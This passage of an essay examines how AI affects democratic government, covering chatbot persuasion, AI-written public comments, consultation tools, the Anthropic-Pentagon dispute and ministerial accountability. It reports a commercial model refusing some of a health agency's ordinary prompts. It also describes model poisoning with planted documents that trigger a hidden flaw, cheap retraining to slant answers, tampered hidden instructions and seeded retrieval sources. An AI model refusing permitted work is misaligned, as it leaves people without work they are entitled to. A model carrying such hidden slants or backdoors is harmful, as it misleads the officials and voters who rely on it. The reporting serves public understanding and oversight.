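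People who saw the warning wrote more and argued more with the chatbot instead of ignoring it. This may be why the warning worked better than the disclosures in earlier experiments, where people who recognised a chatbot's slant, or learned that it belonged to a bank, followed it about as much as anyone else. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning told people that the chatbot was against their party, which gave them a reason to argue back.

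In this experiment, however, ChatGPT had instructions to be truthful, so the warning left people further from the economists' view. A politician could use the same tactic against a chatbot that corrects his false claims. The warning also reduced support for politicians using AI to gather information on policy. If attacks on AI become common, a minister may have to defend consulting a chatbot even when its answer was sound.

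### From a survey answer to a vote

People's opinions can shift a lot in a survey without changing their votes. Someone whose support for a policy rises from 20 to 35 on a 100-point scale still opposes it. In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, though, 48% of participants who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI. Even then, a person who comes to support basic income can still vote for a party that rejects it, because she cares more about crime or prefers that party's candidate. She may also forget the conversation before polling day, hear the opposite case from someone else, or not vote.

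A calculation with invented but moderate numbers shows how few of the voters who ask a chatbot about politics might change their vote because of it. Suppose 15% of voters ask a chatbot about politics, and a tenth of them have a long conversation in which it argues for one side. Suppose 3% of that tenth still hold a changed opinion on election day, and a fifth of those change their vote because of it. The chatbot would then have changed nine votes in every 100,000.

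That would rarely change who wins, but it could in a very close election. About six million people voted for president in Florida in 2000, and George W. Bush won the state, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. Nine in 100,000 of those votes would be 540, if the chatbot pushed everyone in the same direction.

The calculation would change most if people had such conversations more often, but they are still rare. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude asked for a voting recommendation, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. A candidate might also gain more by using AI to persuade a few hundred people to donate or volunteer than by trying to shift millions of votes.

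### Letters and comments written with AI

Between elections, governments learn what people want partly from their letters and comments, and many people now write these with AI. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) examined 4.30 million chatbot conversations and classified 3.9% as political, using a broad definition that includes questions about public services. In these political conversations, people asked for information, drafted text or worked through official documents far more often than they stated an opinion.

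AI writing help can let governments hear from more of their citizens. Someone who is entitled to a benefit but can't write a formal appeal, or who speaks little of the official language, can now send a clear letter. An official who discounted every letter written with AI help would ignore some of the people who previously found it hardest to be heard.

When letters take little effort to write, a legislator learns less from them about how much people care. Suppose 100 people in a district care a lot about a bill and 2,000 care a little. If a letter takes an hour to write, half of those who care a lot might write and nobody else would, so the legislator receives 50 letters, all from people who care a lot. If a chatbot cuts the work to a minute and a tenth of those who care a little write too, she receives 250 letters, 200 of them from people who care only a little.

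Legislators had trouble recognising machine-written letters even before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent 32,398 emails to 7,132 American state legislators, some written by people and the rest by GPT-3, an early language model. Legislators replied to the AI-written emails less often, but the difference was under two percentage points. A reply is weak evidence of influence, because an aide may send a polite answer to everyone. But the experiment shows that most offices did not filter out AI-written mail, and today's models write much better than GPT-3 did.

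The worst abuse is submitting comments under false identities, which doesn't require AI. When the US Federal Communications Commission consulted the public on internet rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including more than seven million that one college student had submitted under invented names. Repeated wording can reveal such a campaign, but a language model can word every comment differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, submitted 1,001 computer-generated comments on a Medicaid proposal in Idaho. People who tried to distinguish them from real comments did about as well as if they had guessed. Weiss told the government what he had done and withdrew the comments.

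In 2025, Southern California's regional air-quality regulator received more than 20,000 comments against proposed rules on gas heaters, and its board rejected the rules. The Los Angeles Times later reported that a campaign had used CiviClick, an AI-assisted platform, to generate opposition. When the regulator contacted a small number of the supposed senders, some said they hadn't written. The check was too small to show how many of the comments were false, and the board may have had other reasons for its vote. But contacting senders was the right kind of check, because a regulator mainly needs to know whether a real person agreed to send the comment. If a resident read and approved an AI-written letter, it still expresses her opinion.

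### Reading thousands of responses

Governments also increasingly use AI to read this mail. Consult, the British government's tool, sorted responses about the water industry into themes roughly as consistently as human experts did. The government reported that the tool's results were also very close to those of officials in an earlier trial, on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers.

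An average score can hide the complete loss of a rare theme. Suppose human experts assign 2,000 theme labels to a set of responses. A tool matches 1,600 of them, misses 400 and adds 400 that the experts didn't assign, which gives it an F1 score of 0.80, about the same as Consult's. If ten of the matched labels marked the only responses about a dangerous culvert and the tool missed those too, its score would fall only to 0.797, even though those ten responses might be the most useful in the consultation to a flood ministry.

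Human checking might not recover them. Experts spent 22 hours checking Consult's work on the water industry, or less than 1.6 seconds per response. At a minute each, they could have read under 3% of the responses, enough to check the main themes but probably not to find one that appears only ten times. The ministry could improve its chances by having the software flag responses that fit no theme well and having people read those first.

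AI-written campaigns make the counting harder. Defra's staff could spot the campaign letters in its flood consultation, but if a campaign has a chatbot reword its letter 10,000 times, each copy may look like an individual view. Even a tool that labels every response correctly would then show one argument dominating the consultation.

### Simulated citizens

A ministry short of time could skip public consultation and ask a language model to answer as the public would. In 2023 Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real American survey respondents and found that its answers reproduced many of the patterns in the respondents' own answers. A researcher can get thousands of such answers in an afternoon, for a small fraction of the cost of a poll.

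In 2024, James Bisbee and colleagues reported that ChatGPT's average answers about political groups were close to those in a large American survey, but varied too little from one simulated person to the next. The results also changed with the wording of the prompt, and the same prompt gave different results a few months later. A minister who relied on such answers might learn roughly where the average voter stood but underestimate how many people strongly disagreed.

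Simulations work better with more information about each person. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues held two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and built a simulation of each person. The simulations matched people's survey answers 85% as often as people matched their own answers when asked again two weeks later. For example, if people repeated 80% of their answers, the simulations would be right about 68% of the time. But anyone conducting these interviews could also ask people about the policy directly.

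Simulated answers could still help a ministry find confusing questions before it runs a real survey. They are least reliable where the ministry most needs to hear from the public, such as on a proposal that nobody has discussed yet. Even an accurate simulation doesn't give residents a say, because they don't know what the model answered on their behalf and can't correct it.

### AI as a mediator

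AI can also help people work out a common position. The best-known experiment is the "Habermas Machine", which Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who wrote about how free discussion can lead people to agreement.

Small groups of people in the UK considered political questions, and each person wrote an opinion. A language model drafted several statements for the group. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combined the predicted rankings to choose one. Members then wrote criticisms, the system produced revised statements, and the group picked its favourite.

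Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterward. The researchers also found that the revised statements took account of dissenters' criticisms while respecting the majority's view. This is encouraging because ordinary AI summaries can underrepresent minority views. The Habermas Machine collects dissenters' objections to its draft, but most people who respond to a consultation have no chance to correct the summary before a minister reads it.

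The result has limits. A preference of 56% is close to an even split, and the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. The members also never spoke to one another, so they couldn't ask about the reasons for each other's views. A statement that everyone can accept may also be too vague to guide a decision. For example, many people who disagree about whether to build a flood wall would probably support the statement "The town needs better flood protection."

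In 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, suggested ideas for the area's future and voted on one another's suggestions, casting about a million votes in a month. Software from Google's Jigsaw unit helped to summarise the results. Because the participants chose to take part, they may not have been typical of the city. But officials, or anyone else, could check any agreement reported in the summary against the votes, which isn't possible with a summary of 50,000 letters.

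### How one distortion can feed another

Voters who are misinformed can pass the error on to the government. Suppose a chatbot invents an expenses scandal, as one did in Demos's test, and 300 voters then ask a chatbot to help them complain to their representative. She receives 300 differently worded letters from real constituents, which look like independent evidence that something is wrong, although they all come from the same mistake.

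Governments can also get a distorted picture of what citizens want, even if no software makes an error. Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 people living near a river want a flood wall, and the other 4,000 would rather restore the wetlands. If one in 100 people from each group responds to a consultation, the ministry gets 60 responses for the wall and 40 for the wetlands. Then a campaign gives wetland supporters an AI writing tool, and three times as many of them respond. The ministry now gets 60 responses for the wall and 120 for the wetlands, and Consult correctly labels two thirds of the responses as favouring wetlands.

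The ministry publishes that figure on its website. Chatbots may well repeat it, since 41.5% of the links in States United's test led to state and local government sources. A chatbot could then tell a voter who asks what local people want that two thirds prefer wetlands, and it might not mention that the figure comes from only 180 responses. Some supporters of the wall may decide that they have lost and not respond to the next consultation, which would make it more lopsided.

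The ministry could check the figure by surveying a random sample of residents. A sample of 1,000 would put support for the wall at about 60%, give or take three points, however many letters the campaign had sent. The ministry would have to run the survey before chatbots told many residents that their neighbours wanted wetlands.

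## Who controls the models that governments rely on

The flood ministry can detect a lopsided consultation by surveying residents, but it would have more trouble detecting a change in the language model used to read the responses. Several companies and officials can alter the model's answers, and the ministry can see little of what they do.

### Five places to change an answer

| What someone could change | Who can change it | Could an outside user notice? |
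|---|---|---|
| The text the model learns from | The developer, and anyone whose writing the developer collects | Hardly ever |
| Later training on preferred answers | The developer, or anyone who has a copy of the model | Only by comparing many answers |
| Hidden instructions | The developer, or whoever runs the tool | If the change is crude or the instructions are public |
| Retrieved sources | The search provider, website owners, or whoever fills the document store | Often, if the answer links to them |
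| The government's own configuration | Officials and their contractors | Staff might, but the public wouldn't |

Outsiders can tamper with the training text because developers collect much of it from the open web. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents could give a hidden flaw to a small model or to one more than 20 times larger. The flaw was a harmless one that made the model write gibberish when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. A user who never typed the phrase would not have noticed it. The researchers didn't test whether planted documents could make a model favour one flood policy, which is probably harder.

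Retraining a model to change its political slant can be cheap. In 2023 David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, spent less than $300 retraining an OpenAI model to give conservative answers to political questions. He made the slant clear by naming the model RightWingGPT, but a small, unannounced change would be much harder to spot. Suppose a model recommends flood walls in 50% of its answers to a neutral question, and a new version recommends them in 60%. A minister, who will probably ask only once, could not detect the difference. A tester would have to ask each version nearly 400 times to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

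The best-known changes to hidden instructions involve Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed it and said an employee had added it without approval. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed another unauthorised change and started publishing Grok's instructions. In July, Grok posted praise of Hitler after xAI told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI blamed outdated instructions that an update had brought back. Less than a week later, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

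Users caught these changes because the results were strange. Nobody would have noticed an instruction to mention costs before benefits. Publishing the instructions helps, but readers have to trust that the company has published the ones it uses.

Retrieved sources are easier to inspect. In July 2025, users who asked Grok about Israel and the Palestinians could see that it had searched for Musk's posts before answering. Other people can plant material for a chatbot to find. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, published 3.6 million articles in 2024, though few people seem to read them. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about false claims the network had spread, and they repeated the claims about a third of the time. Researchers who tested four chatbots later that year got a much lower figure, 5%, and found that the chatbots mostly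 cited the network on subjects that reliable outlets had barely covered. This suggests that the risk is low when a minister asks about a major war, but high enough to make checking the links worthwhile when the question is about an obscure claim, such as one about a border town.

The government's choice of which version of a model to use matters too. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic offered national security agencies a version with fewer restrictions. It worked with the government to fix the problem at the CDC, and nobody there seems to have suspected bad intentions. Staff could complain because they could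 see the refusals. If the model had given them vaguer answers instead, they might not have realised anything was wrong.

When many people share control of a system, each can blame someone else. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) examined six surveillance, policing and targeting systems, from American licence plate readers to a Chinese police platform. It found that developers, administrators and users had all made choices that enabled authoritarian practices, and that splitting a system among many parties made it harder to hold anyone accountable. The study can't show how often this happens, because the six systems were already controversial when they were selected. None of them was a chatbot, but a chatbot that advises a ministry involves at least as many people.

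### When five analysts repeat one model

Widespread reliance on a model can cause trouble even if nobody tampers with it. If many people or offices use the same source, they can all make the same mistake, which is called correlated error.

Suppose five analysts each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a dam will survive the winter, and the minister follows the majority. Each analyst is wrong 20% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is wrong if three, four or five of them are wrong:

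10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

If five analysts are each wrong 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 5.8% of the time. If all five repeat the answer of one model that is also wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong 20% of the time. If only two repeat the model and the other three think for themselves, the figure is 10.4%. If three repeat it, the figure is 20%, because those three always form the majority and the other two can't change the result.

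Agreement among analysts also becomes misleading. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand, five independent analysts who all agree are wrong only about once in 1,000 times. Five who repeat the model always agree, and they are wrong one time in five. A minister who doesn't know where their answers came from could easily mistake this for independent agreement. AlgorithmWatch warns that officials who prompt chatbots in similar ways may produce this kind of false consensus.

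The model could be more accurate than the analysts. If it's wrong only 5% of the time, five people who copy it will be wrong slightly less often than the majority of five independent analysts who are each wrong 20% of the time. A government might reasonably rely on the model for routine questions. But when the model is wrong, every office that uses it is wrong at the same time, and there may be no dissenting memo to warn the minister.

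Using models from different companies protects against shared mistakes less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The models in the study are older than those governments use now, but if the pattern has continued, newer models may be more alike in their mistakes. The five models that recommended the same small party to left-leaning Japanese voters came from three companies.

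Shared errors can make a second opinion much less reliable. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of four-option questions. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 4% of questions, and when they agree they are wrong about 2% of the time. Now suppose both are wrong on 10% of questions, and give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. When they agree, they are wrong about 8% of the time. Asking a second model still helps, since one model alone is wrong 20% of the time, but its agreement is weaker evidence than agreement from an equally accurate independent expert. A ministry could measure the overlap itself by giving both models old questions whose answers it now knows.

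### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also restrict how a government uses its model. In 2026, such restrictions led to the most serious confrontation so far between a government and an AI company. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, including in Maven. Anthropic's terms let them use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

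In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that AI had changed surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

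On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who leads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would label the company a "supply chain risk", a category that Congress created to protect military systems from sabotage. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the label would imply that Claude was too dangerous to use, while invoking the act would imply that the military couldn't do without it.

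Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving those that depended on them up to six months. Hegseth announced the label and told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military. Within days the Treasury, the State Department and many other agencies were removing Claude. No other American company had received the label by September, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

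The government argues that elected officials should control how it uses AI, because voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance or weapons but can't remove Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, makes the argument more carefully. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but not that it may become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". An officer under attack can't wait for a supplier's permission. The best evidence that one might have to comes from Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei. He said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time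 to get an exception to one of its limits.

Anthropic bases its case on a supplier's right to decide what it sells and to explain why. It knows more than its customers about how its models fail, and it says the models can't safely handle some uses. In its latest appeal, it argues that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

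These principles conflict less than the rhetoric suggests. Nobody disputes that the Pentagon can buy from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. If that was true, Anthropic had no veto. It would have come much closer to having one if no other company could do the work. The courts had to decide whether the government could go beyond choosing another supplier and cut Anthropic off from other agencies and customers.

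The US District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic could see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The two limits existed only in the contract. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before using. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. That is only partly reassuring, because the same risk applies to every model the government might buy instead.

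### Where the case stands

Two courts have reached opposite conclusions, partly because Hegseth labelled Anthropic a risk under two separate laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism. She blocked Trump's order to the agencies, cancelled Hegseth's instruction to contractors, and struck down one of the two designations. She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close here" on the contract the day after the formal decision to treat Anthropic as a risk.

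On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. Lin's finding that Anthropic can't switch off an installed model addresses part of this concern. But a model could still refuse a request at a bad moment because of its training, as the commercial version of Claude did at the health agency.

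The wording of the laws may explain some of the difference. The law Lin considered covers sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers "any person". But the wording can't explain why one court found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its views and the other found that it hadn't.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Full courts seldom rehear cases, so a rehearing is far from certain. A government appeal in the California case was also still open in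 October.

For now, civilian agencies can use Claude, while the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from military contracts. Congress could settle part of the argument. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that a defence bill under consideration in July would have prohibited the government from labelling an American company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. Congress could also decide when the military may use autonomous weapons or AI surveillance. A law would express elected control better than a company's terms of service or a minister's deadline.

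### Political requirements on models

Anthropic's limits concerned how the Pentagon could use Claude, but governments have also tried to influence the opinions that models express. In July 2025 Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it should not favour "ideological dogmas"; the order's example is diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A supplier that breaks the rules can lose its contract and have to pay for its system's removal.

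Parts of the order are sensible. It cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes and America's founding fathers when it drew them, and no agency should pay for pictures like that by accident. The exception for judgements that users can see is also useful, because it encourages suppliers to disclose their hidden instructions. A minister would want to know if her chatbot's instructions favoured one side.

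The politicians who enforce neutrality also decide what it means. Suppose an official asks why floods do more damage in some neighbourhoods than in others, and part of the accurate answer is that past housing discrimination pushed black families onto low ground. A supplier that fears losing its contract might train its model to leave that out. The official would get an incomplete answer with no sign of what was missing, and so would voters if the supplier sold the same model to the public. There seems to be no published test of whether the order has changed any model's answers. A researcher could ask versions from before and after July 2025 the same questions, but companies also change their models for other reasons, so the order might not explain any differences.

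The Anthropic dispute could have a similar effect without any rule about content. The company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Other suppliers may decide to avoid annoying the government, for example by making their models less likely to criticise the president's policies. This is speculation, but a company could easily make such a change, and it would be hard for anyone else to detect.

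State governments have applied pressure too. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after some chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Because a ranking like that is an opinion rather than a factual error, a company can satisfy the complaint only by training its chatbot to rank Trump higher or to refuse the question.

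China goes much further. Since 2023 its rules have required generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek have refused to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Anyone can detect such refusals by asking the models about it. DeepSeek also lets people download its models, so others can remove some of these restrictions. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a DeepSeek model that it had retrained to answer such questions. A government that used this version would be relying on Perplexity's choices in place of some of DeepSeek's.

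### Building or buying

A government worried about this could build its own tools. Britain tried with Redbox, its briefing tool. In summer 2025 officials were sending it 30,000 messages a week, but by October the government was winding it down, AlgorithmWatch reports, partly because many departments could use Microsoft's Copilot Chat at no extra cost. The Cabinet Office has been moving to Google's Gemini, and the Ministry of Justice arranged for 2,500 civil servants to use ChatGPT.

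Redbox gave the government less independence than "in-house" suggests. The consultancy Accenture helped to build it, and it ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials could write the hidden instructions, choose the documents and keep records of prompts, so they controlled the last three rows of the table, but they had no control over the models' training. Trump's order would have forced an American agency using the same tool to drop one of its two model suppliers.

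Switzerland's GovGPT uses LLaMA, a model that Meta lets others download and run on their own computers. Once a government has a copy, Meta can't suddenly change or withdraw it. The Swiss can also test their copy for as long as they like, because it won't change in the meantime. But Meta still chose the training text and the preferred answers, and the copy won't improve, so somebody has to decide when to replace it. Retraining the model would give the Swiss more control, but they would then have to defend their own choices about what makes a good political answer.

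A government can go further and fund a model built from scratch. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released a model called Apertus, along with its training data and methods. Outsiders can look for gaps in the training text, which they can't do with Claude or GPT. Tracing a particular answer about flood walls back to that text would still take a lot of work.

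Buying from several companies is easier. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in April 2026 that the agency "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to limit its use of AI, and that it was looking to use several suppliers, according to Government Executive. Using several suppliers protects the CIA if one refuses a request or goes out of business. It gives much less protection against mistakes that the models share, and none against a political requirement that applies to every supplier.

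Building a model in-house moves control from a company to the government, but not necessarily to voters. A minister who controls the instructions could tell her department's chatbot to describe her flood scheme favourably, and every official who used it would get slightly slanted advice. Sania and colleagues found that centralised systems under executive control, particularly in security and military institutions, often escaped formal oversight. When a government buys a tool, auditors can at least ask to see the contract. If the department writes the instructions itself, parliament may need to ask to see them.

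## Who answers for a decision that AI helped to shape

A parliament that asks to see a ministry's hidden instructions is trying to hold somebody to account. In Bovens's definition, accountability consists of explanation, questioning, judgement and consequences. All four depend on people knowing roughly how the decision was made, so unrecorded AI influence can cause problems at every stage.

### Explanations that leave out the model

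Suppose a member of parliament asks the flood minister why she never considered moving the coastal residents. She replies that her officials didn't propose it. The official who sent her the options says he read the draft carefully and found no mistakes. Both are telling the truth, but neither knows that the AI model that wrote the draft left out relocation because somebody's prompt asked for "walls or repairs", so parliament still doesn't learn why the option was missing.

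A model can also write the explanation. In *Das komfortable Gefühl einer in sich stimmigen Erzählung*, an investigation for the German newspaper Die Zeit, Schach (2026) found that AI had apparently written much of several speeches and articles by Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister. Members of parliament from the opposition party Die Linke later summarised the findings, writing that at least one speech was entirely AI-generated and that AI had probably written whole passages of others, including four he gave in parliament. According to ntv's *Digitalminister Wildberger ließ Texte von KI schreiben* (2026), he admitted that guest articles had appeared without any label. Kammer (2026) reported in *FAS nimmt Gastbeitrag von Digitalminister offline* that one newspaper took his article offline.

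Ministers have always read out words that other people wrote, but a good speechwriter asks the minister why he wants a policy, or already knows because she was in the room. A model can write reasons without this information. In the Romanian experiment, models wrote convincing official reasons for bills from little more than a description. If a minister reads out reasons produced this way, parliament may debate considerations that played no part in his decision.

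### Requests for ministers' prompts

Few people remember what they typed into a chatbot a year ago, so anyone who wants to question a minister about it needs the records. In Britain, journalists and members of the public can request official records under the Freedom of Information Act. Early in 2025 they began requesting the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary.

Peter Kyle's department, DSIT, refused a request for his whole ChatGPT history. Kyle had used the same account for personal and official questions, and the department calculated that separating them would cost more than £600, the limit for a request to central government. DSIT granted a request for only his official prompts and the answers on 11 March, according to its *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025). The release contained seven questions, AlgorithmWatch reports. Kyle had asked why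 small British businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "quantum" meant, according to The Independent.

Most of Kyle's questions are harmless, and looking up "quantum" is part of a minister's job. His question about small businesses comes closest to asking for policy advice. Because the exchange is public, a member of parliament could ask him whether he checked the answer and what he did with it. The release can't show whether the answer affected any policy.

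Three days later, somebody asked for the official chatbot records of four other ministers in the department. DSIT (2025) confirmed that it held the records but withheld them all, calling the request "vexatious". In this part of the law, the word can refer to the work a request would cause, whatever the requester's motives. The department said it would have to pick out exempt material scattered through a large volume of data, and suggested a narrower request. Its letter also justified the refusal by referring to Kyle's ChatGPT history, which this request did not cover, so the department may have reused text from an earlier reply.

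The burden may well be real, but it makes the ministers who use chatbots most the hardest to question about that use. The £600 limit covers 24 hours of work at the official rate of £25 an hour. If an official needs one minute to decide whether each exchange was personal or official, she can sort 1,440 in that time. Seven questions would fall easily within the limit, but a minister who consults a chatbot ten times a day produces 2,500 exchanges in a year of 250 working days.

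Requesters now use AI as well. *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from the British information regulator (ICO), describes officials' complaints about long, repetitive requests that chatbots seem to have drafted. The regulator reminds officials that they may refuse excessively burdensome requests, but also confirms that AI prompts and answers from their work are subject to freedom of information law, even when the answers are wrong, and that authorities must search any AI tool that stores them.

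In Germany, the argument has been about whether official records exist at all. Digital minister Wildberger told Die Zeit in December 2025 that he often used chatbots for one or two hours a day to organise his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch asked for the prompts, his ministry replied that he had so far used no chatbots in his role as minister. Both statements could be true if he counted all of this use as private, as Die Linke's account of the interview suggests he did. AlgorithmWatch objects that a digital minister's thoughts affect his decisions and his ministry's work, so it is hard to see how organising them could fall outside his job.

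After the reports about Wildberger's speeches, a ministry spokesman confirmed that the minister used AI "as a support tool", according to Bernama's *German Digital Minister Faces Scrutiny For Use Of AI In Official Texts* (2026). Die Linke then asked the government which models had helped with the speeches, what the prompts were, and whether the ministry's files showed any of this. The government described prompts and the extent of AI use as interim results of internal work, and said it had no further information (Bundesregierung, 2026). It had no figures on how long the ministry's leaders spend with chatbots. When asked directly whether Wildberger had used one in his official work, the government referred to its other answers, in which it neither confirmed nor denied this.

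The government has a reasonable argument for some of this. Officials need to try out bad ideas in private, and nobody expects a ministry to publish every draft. The government also wrote that people check AI-generated text and are always responsible for it, so parliament knows that Wildberger is responsible for his speeches but has nothing to question him about.

### Many hands and the nearest human

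Even with good records, a forum has to work out who contributed what before it can judge anyone. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it can be hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the results.

Thompson rejected the two obvious ways around this. Blaming whoever is at the top ignores what that person knew and could have prevented, and blaming the whole organisation lets its members off individually. He wanted to judge officials by their own acts and omissions. He would excuse those who acted under compulsion or in ignorance, but not those who should have found out what they didn't know.

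A language model adds its developer and suppliers to the chain, and everyone in it can more credibly say they didn't know. The developer didn't know that a ministry would ask about flood walls, and the minister didn't know that anyone had used a model. Under Thompson's test, much depends on whether she should have asked. It would have been odd ten years ago for a minister to ask whether a machine had drafted her options, but now it seems negligent not to.

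The anthropologist Madeleine Elish worries that blame will settle too easily on one person. In what she calls a "moral crumple zone", a person takes the blame when an automated system they barely controlled fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. The name comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

In 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Arizona killed a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking, but prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. Only the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, faced charges. She pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Police said she had been watching a television programme on her phone, so she deserved some of the blame. Edmond Awad and colleagues found in 2020 that the public also tends to put more of the blame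 on the human driver when the driver and an automated car share control and both make mistakes.

In government, the person closest to the AI's output might be the analyst who pasted a model's ranking into a briefing, or the officer who approved the coordinates of the school in Minab. The Carltona principle instead places responsibility on the minister. Two scandals show where blame ended up in practice, although they involved older automated systems rather than language models.

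### Robodebt

From 2015, Australia's government used software to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The software used simple arithmetic to spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, then compared the result with the income the person had reported while on benefits.

Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. The software would count A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing. She would get a letter about the discrepancy, and if she couldn't produce old payslips to explain it, the government would demand money she didn't owe. A federal judge found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

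In 2023, a royal commission on the scheme found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that this use of averaging didn't fit the law. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, had been briefed that the plan would need new legislation, but the 2015 cabinet proposal indicated that it wouldn't. The commission concluded that Morrison had allowed the cabinet to be misled because he didn't ask why this had changed. Morrison rejected the finding. His case is close to Thompson's test, because the commission held him responsible for something he says he didn't know. It also shows that officials can leave a crucial fact out of a briefing even when AI isn't involved.

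The scheme also survived a ruling against it. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that reviews welfare decisions, ruled that averaging incomes couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, and the tribunal didn't publish rulings at that level, so few people heard about the decision. The government kept averaging incomes until November 2019, when it conceded a case in the federal court.

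No minister lost office over Robodebt. Morrison became prime minister in 2018, and his defeat in the 2022 election had many causes. Kathryn Campbell, who had run the department responsible for the scheme, resigned from a senior defence job soon after the commission reported. A public service inquiry found in 2024 that she, another former department head and ten other officials had broken the code of conduct a total of 97 times. It could penalise only those who still worked for the government, and it dismissed none of them.

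Taxpayers paid the compensation. The government agreed to pay A$112 million in 2020, on top of refunds, and another A$475 million in September 2025. Nobody had faced criminal charges by then. The royal commission had referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in 2024 not to investigate them but reversed that decision in February 2025.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

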